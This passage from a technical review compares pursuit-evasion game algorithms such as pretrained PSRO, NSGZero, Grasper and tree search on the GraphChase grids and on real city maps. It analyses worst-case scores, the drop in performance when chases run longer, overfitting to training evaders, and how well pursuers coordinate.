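Against the pursuer's best strategy, an evader who leaves M without waiting meets the pursuer with probability 1/4. An evader who waits once escapes if the pursuer has already left C, and otherwise has to guess on the last step, so the pursuer succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The evader can limit any pursuer's chance of success to 1/4 by using the same probabilities.

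The extra step halves the value of the game, from 1/2 to 1/4, so a lower score in a longer chase does not by itself show that the pursuers' strategy has failed.

### Grids with known answers

GraphChase includes small grids with four pursuers and one evader, for which Zhuang and colleagues work out the best capture probability by hand. In one 5 × 5 grid, this probability is 0.5. Pursuers can reach two of the exits in three steps, before the evader can get there. Two useful exits remain, and only one pursuer can reach either of them in time. This pursuer and the evader each pick one of the two at random, so they choose the same exit half the time. The same kind of reasoning gives 0.5 for one of the 7 × 7 grids. In the other two grids, the pursuers can always catch the evader.

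The table gives the pseudo worst case after training, averaged over three runs.

| Algorithm | 5 × 5, answer 0.5 | 5 × 5, answer 1 | 7 × 7, answer 0.5 | 7 × 7, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.493 | 0.975 | 0.486 | 0.980 |
| Grasper | 0.455 | 0.952 | 0.485 | 0.978 |
| NSGZero | 0.467 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 1.000 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.442 | 0.846 | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| CFR-MIX | 0.417 | 0.550 | 0.212 | 0.225 |

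CFR-MIX's low scores on the larger grids must come from how it learns, because all four grids have optimal product strategies, which CFR-MIX could represent. If a team can make capture certain by randomising, every plan it might draw must also make capture certain, so the pursuers can agree on one plan and need no randomness. Where the best possible score is 0.5, only one pursuer has to randomise. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that CFR-MIX does badly because it can only learn product strategies, but NSGZero's pursuers also choose independently, and they score 1.000 where capture can be certain.

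For the same reason, a high score on these grids does not show that an algorithm can correlate the pursuers' random choices. The answer of 0.5 also assumes that the evader commits to an exit. As in the three-step chase, an evader who waits and watches might do better.

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Grasper's original code scored 0.786 on the last grid, compared with 0.978 for the GraphChase version, which makes fuller use of the training data it collects.

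### Six real maps

| Map | Vertices | Time limit | Grasper | Pretrained PSRO | NSGZero | NSG-NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 65 | 7 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.854 |
| Mumbai | 71 | 8 | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.701 |
| Singapore | 158 | 12 | 0.997 | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.800 |
| Scotland Yard | 200 | 9 | 0.988 | 0.157 | 0.998 | 0.553 |
| Times Square | 242 | 16 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
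| Manhattan | 620 | 13 | 0.590 | 0.131 | 0.006 | 0.411 |

The pseudo worst case can only overstate how well the pursuers do, so the scores near zero on Times Square mean that the evader almost always gets away. They do not show whether a better team could have stopped it. If the evader starts closer to some exit than any pursuer does, the value of the game is zero and all four algorithms may have played as well as possible.

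The Manhattan results are more informative because the algorithms' scores differ so much. NSGZero scored 0.006 and Grasper scored 0.590, so NSGZero's low score reflects a weakness of its strategy, at least against the sampled routes. The high scores on the other maps are harder to interpret because the pursuers may have left open a route that the sample missed.

### Longer chases, slower roads and larger grids

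To test how well strategies cope with change, Zhuang and colleagues trained pursuers on the 7 × 7 grids with a time limit of four steps and then tested them, without further training, with a limit of eight. In a separate test, they gave every road a random travel time.

| Algorithm | Answer 0.5: 4 steps | Answer 0.5: 8 steps | Answer 1: 4 steps | Answer 1: 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.477 | 0.385 | 0.996 | 0.077 |
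| Grasper | 0.481 | 0.236 | 0.989 | 0.195 |
| NSGZero | 0.396 | 0.220 | 0.741 | 0.145 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.466 | 0.107 | 0.982 | 0.267 |

With pretrained PSRO, the pursuers' win rate falls from 0.996 in the short chase to 0.077 in the long one. The known answers for the short chase do not apply to eight steps, because extra time can only help the evader, so some of the drop may be unavoidable.

The four-step scores also differ from those in the earlier table. On the grid where capture can be certain, NSGZero drops from 1.000 to 0.741 and NSG-NFSP rises from 0.637 to 0.982, which reverses their order. The listed time limit for the main 7 × 7 experiments is seven steps, which may explain the difference. Either way, the ranking of these algorithms depends on details of the test.

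Random travel times cut pretrained PSRO's score from 0.983 to 0.111 and Grasper's from 0.978 to 0.259 on the same grid. The best possible score on the changed map is unknown, since a slow road may delay a pursuer more than the evader. Zhuang and colleagues left NSGZero out of this test because its search assumes that every road takes one step.

On a 100 × 100 grid with four pursuers, twelve exits and a limit of 200 steps, no algorithm finished training within several days. Even on a 30 × 30 grid, a run was still listing the evader's paths after two days. The evader has about 10²⁹ shortest routes to an exit 50 blocks east and 50 blocks north, not counting detours. The algorithms failed because of how they represent the evader, so these runs don't show how well the pursuers would have coordinated.

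### Evaders who decide as they go

An evader who chooses each move during the chase does not need a list of paths. Zhuang and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train such an evader and an opposing team on the Mumbai map. Pretrained PSRO's pursuers caught this evader in 94% of 1,000 chases, compared with 98% against the evader from their own training. The PPO team caught the PPO evader 74% of the time and the Pretrained PSRO evader 56% of the time.

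Results were much worse on a version of the map with realistic travel times. On this version, Zhuang and colleagues also tested rule-based guards, who each go to the most threatened exit that they can reach fastest, and two rule-based evaders.

| Evader | PPO pursuers | Rule-based guards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Takes the shortest path to an exit | 0.0% | 100% |
| Changes exits to avoid nearby pursuers | 0.1% | 100% |

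The guards always caught both simple evaders but almost never caught the trained one. The second simple evader reacts to the pursuers, so a reactive evader does not necessarily make a test hard. The PPO team never caught an evader that the guards always caught, so its strategy was clearly poor. One possible reason is that its training opponent escaped so often that the pursuers rarely received a reward to learn from.

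### Worst paths and a searching evader

Kumar and colleagues tested their tree search on the platform's 7 × 7 grids and Scotland Yard board, and on a map of Atlanta. They compared it with pretrained PSRO, NSGZero and two simpler strategies. In the first, the pursuers head for the evader's expected route to the nearest exit. In the second, the team splits into single pursuers and pairs, which follow the exact solutions of the small games without search.

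Kumar and colleagues tested each team against the fixed path and the shortest path that were worst for it, and also against an evader that uses their tree search. The scores appear to be capture rates between 0 and 1, although the paper defines the payoff for an escape as −1. None of the scores is negative, and on the hard grid the best worst-path scores are just below 0.5, the capture probability that GraphChase gives as the answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, that probability would be a score of 0.

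The searching evader has two versions, one using regret matching and the other using decoupled UCT. The table gives the lower of each team's two scores against them, with time limits of nine steps on the Scotland Yard board and six on the grid.

| Pursuers | Scotland Yard: worst shortest path | Scotland Yard: worst path | Scotland Yard: searching evader | Hard grid: worst path | Hard grid: searching evader |
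|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception rule | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Small-game solutions only | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| NSGZero | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Tree search, regret matching | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Tree search, decoupled UCT | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

On the Scotland Yard board, pretrained PSRO and NSGZero do very well against evaders that take shortest paths, but each has at least one path that nearly always beats it. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the shortest-path evaders used in training. Tree search does slightly worse against shortest paths but far better against detours, probably because it plans from the current position instead of relying on positions it saw in training.

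The searching evader is a weaker test on this board than the worst fixed path. The difference is extreme in Atlanta, where NSGZero's pursuers score 0.00 against the worst path and 1.00 against both searching evaders. The evader looks at most four moves ahead, so it may miss a detour that helps it only later.

Reacting to the pursuers helps the evader on the hard grid. Tree search with regret matching scores 0.46 against the worst path, close to the optimal 0.5, but only 0.07 against a searching evader. The best reacting evader would do at least as well as the evader in either test, so these pursuers can guarantee at most 0.07 on the hard grid and at most 0.73 on the Scotland Yard board. It is unclear how much of the gap on the hard grid is due to weak pursuit, because even optimal pursuers might guarantee well below 0.5 against a reacting evader.

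### One algorithm, one board, two opposite scores

NSGZero scores 0.998 on the Scotland Yard board in GraphChase and 0.00 in the worst-path test of Kumar and colleagues, although both use 200 vertices and a limit of nine steps. The different metrics could explain this gap. If the evader always escapes on one route in a thousand and the pursuers block all the others, the pursuers' average success rate over routes is 0.999 and their minimum is 0.

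However, Kumar and colleagues also report that NSGZero averages only 0.54 over sampled routes to all the exits. GraphChase averages the results for each exit separately and takes the lowest, which cannot be higher than the overall average. If both groups had tested the same strategy on the same kind of routes, GraphChase's figure could not have been above 0.54.

Something besides the formula must therefore differ. GraphChase may sample more direct routes, which would make its 0.998 more comparable to the 0.98 against shortest paths. The starting positions, exits or trained networks may also differ. Pretrained PSRO's scores are easier to reconcile, since its 0.157 in GraphChase lies between the 0.05 that Kumar and colleagues found for the worst path and the 0.97 they found for the worst shortest path.

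### What a longer chase reveals

Kumar and colleagues also extended the time limit against the searching evader, from six steps to twelve on the grids and from nine to twenty on the other maps. On the easy grid, against the evader with regret matching, pretrained PSRO fell from 0.99 to 0.62 and NSGZero from 1.00 to 0.14. The team that only follows small-game solutions stayed at 1.00, and both versions of tree search fell from 1.00 to 0.98.

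This helps to interpret the collapse in GraphChase. If the longer chase had been unwinnable, the other teams should have collapsed too. The result suggests that much of the loss comes from strategies tuned to a short time limit, though it does not give the value of the longer game, because the searching evader is not the strongest possible.

Poor coordination is a less likely cause, because the small-game team coordinates only within pairs but still held up longer than the strategies researchers had trained for the whole team. Kumar and colleagues solved the small games without a deadline, so those solutions already account for an evader that delays.

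### Removing the two-pursuer solutions

The clearest evidence about coordination comes from an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues removed parts of their method. One version of the tree search uses shortest-path rules instead of moves suggested by the solved games. Another keeps the single-pursuer solutions but drops those for pairs. The table gives worst-path scores for the version with regret matching.

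| Version | Easy grid | Hard grid | Scotland Yard | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Without moves from solved games | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Without two-pursuer solutions | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Removing the two-pursuer solutions lowers the score on the Scotland Yard board from 0.73 to 0.15, or from 0.68 to 0.12 with decoupled UCT. Two-pursuer solutions without any search score 0.27, so on this board knowing how pairs work together helps more than looking ahead without that knowledge.

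On the hard grid, the loss of the pairs makes no difference to the regret-matching version. Kumar and colleagues point out that chases there end within a few steps. This lack of difference also fits the calculation behind the answer of 0.5, in which a single pursuer decides the outcome.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of coordination. The search uses the two-pursuer solutions both to suggest moves and to estimate how good each position is, so removing them also makes those estimates worse. An experiment that removed only the two-pursuer move suggestions and kept the estimates would separate the two effects.

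### Strategies on unfamiliar maps

Lu and colleagues tested the network from Equilibrium Policy Generalization on ten maps it had not seen in training. In the main test, the maps have no exits, and two pursuers have 128 steps to get next to the evader. An optimal team can always do this, so every failure is due to the strategy. The table shows the network's success against the solver's evader and against an evader trained to beat the network. It also shows the results for pursuers who take the shortest path towards the solver's evader.

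| Map | Network, solver's evader | Network, trained evader | Shortest-path pursuers, solver's evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland Yard board | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| Times Square | 98% | 95% | 14% |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 98% | 81% |
| Sagrada Família | 66% | 76% | 4% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 67% | 2% |
| The Bund | 60% | 56% | 13% |

The network does well on unfamiliar maps, but on the Bund it falls at least 44 percentage points short of the optimum. The trained evader is not a best response, because on several maps the pursuers catch it more often than they catch the solver's evader. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network may be hard to exploit, but 20,000 training games may also have been too few.

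Training an evader had a much larger effect on the limited-sight network from *R2PS*, where Lu and colleagues used 30,000 training games. What the evader knows can matter just as much. Around the Sagrada Família, the same network caught a stationary evader in 99% of games, a strong evader who moved simultaneously in 96%, and one who knew the pursuers' next move in only 20%.

With six pursuers and full sight, the network from Equilibrium Policy Generalization catches the evader 85% to 100% of the time. Capture requires three pursuers to be next to the evader at once, so this result suggests good coordination. However, the evader in this test relies on an approximate solution that divides the pursuers into pairs, so it may be easier to catch than an optimal evader.

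An exact solution can also be too specialised. On a map of Singapore, Lu and colleagues changed the capture rule to require both pursuers, instead of just one, to be next to the evader. The success rate of the solver's strategy, which was optimal under the old rule, fell from 100% to 4%, while the network's fell from 78% to 49%. Under the old rule, the second pursuer did not need to come close once the first could finish the chase.

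Lu and colleagues also tested five pursuers on maps with eight exits and a limit of ten steps. Without further training, the network succeeded 63.7% of the time on a grid and 65.2% on the Scotland Yard board. Among earlier methods given ten minutes of extra training, only Grasper matched this, and only on the Scotland Yard board. The comparison is approximate because Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the rules Grasper's developers used to exclude very easy and very hard starting positions. The figures are averages over 1,000 random starts and do not measure how the network would do against a worst-case evader.

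### Poor coordination or overfitting?

In the three-exit game, pursuers who choose exits uniformly and independently coordinate badly, but they do equally well against every evader, so they don't overfit. Pursuers who always go to A and B coordinate perfectly but overfit. They do as well as possible against a uniformly random evader but never catch one who goes to C.

This suggests comparing a team's score against its training opponent with the best score any team could get against that opponent. A large shortfall points to poor coordination or poor learning in general. If the shortfall is small but the score drops against other evaders, the team has overfitted. By this standard, pretrained PSRO and NSGZero overfit on the Scotland Yard board, since they catch nearly every evader that takes a shortest path but fail against one that takes a detour.

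Coordination may matter even there, because a detour can lead the pursuers into positions they never saw in training, where two of them might head for the same exit. The capture rate does not show whether that happened or whether each pursuer separately misjudged the evader. Even the first comparison is impossible on Manhattan, where GraphChase reports one score per algorithm.

Researchers could tell apart the causes of a team's losses by freezing the evader that beats it and retraining the pursuers, first one at a time and then all together. Pursuers who always go to exits A and B can stop losing to an evader at C if one of them changes exits. Pursuers who choose exits independently can improve against a uniformly random evader only if both change. GraphChase, Kumar and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues report how often their teams fail against stronger evaders, but not how the teams score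 after each kind of retraining.
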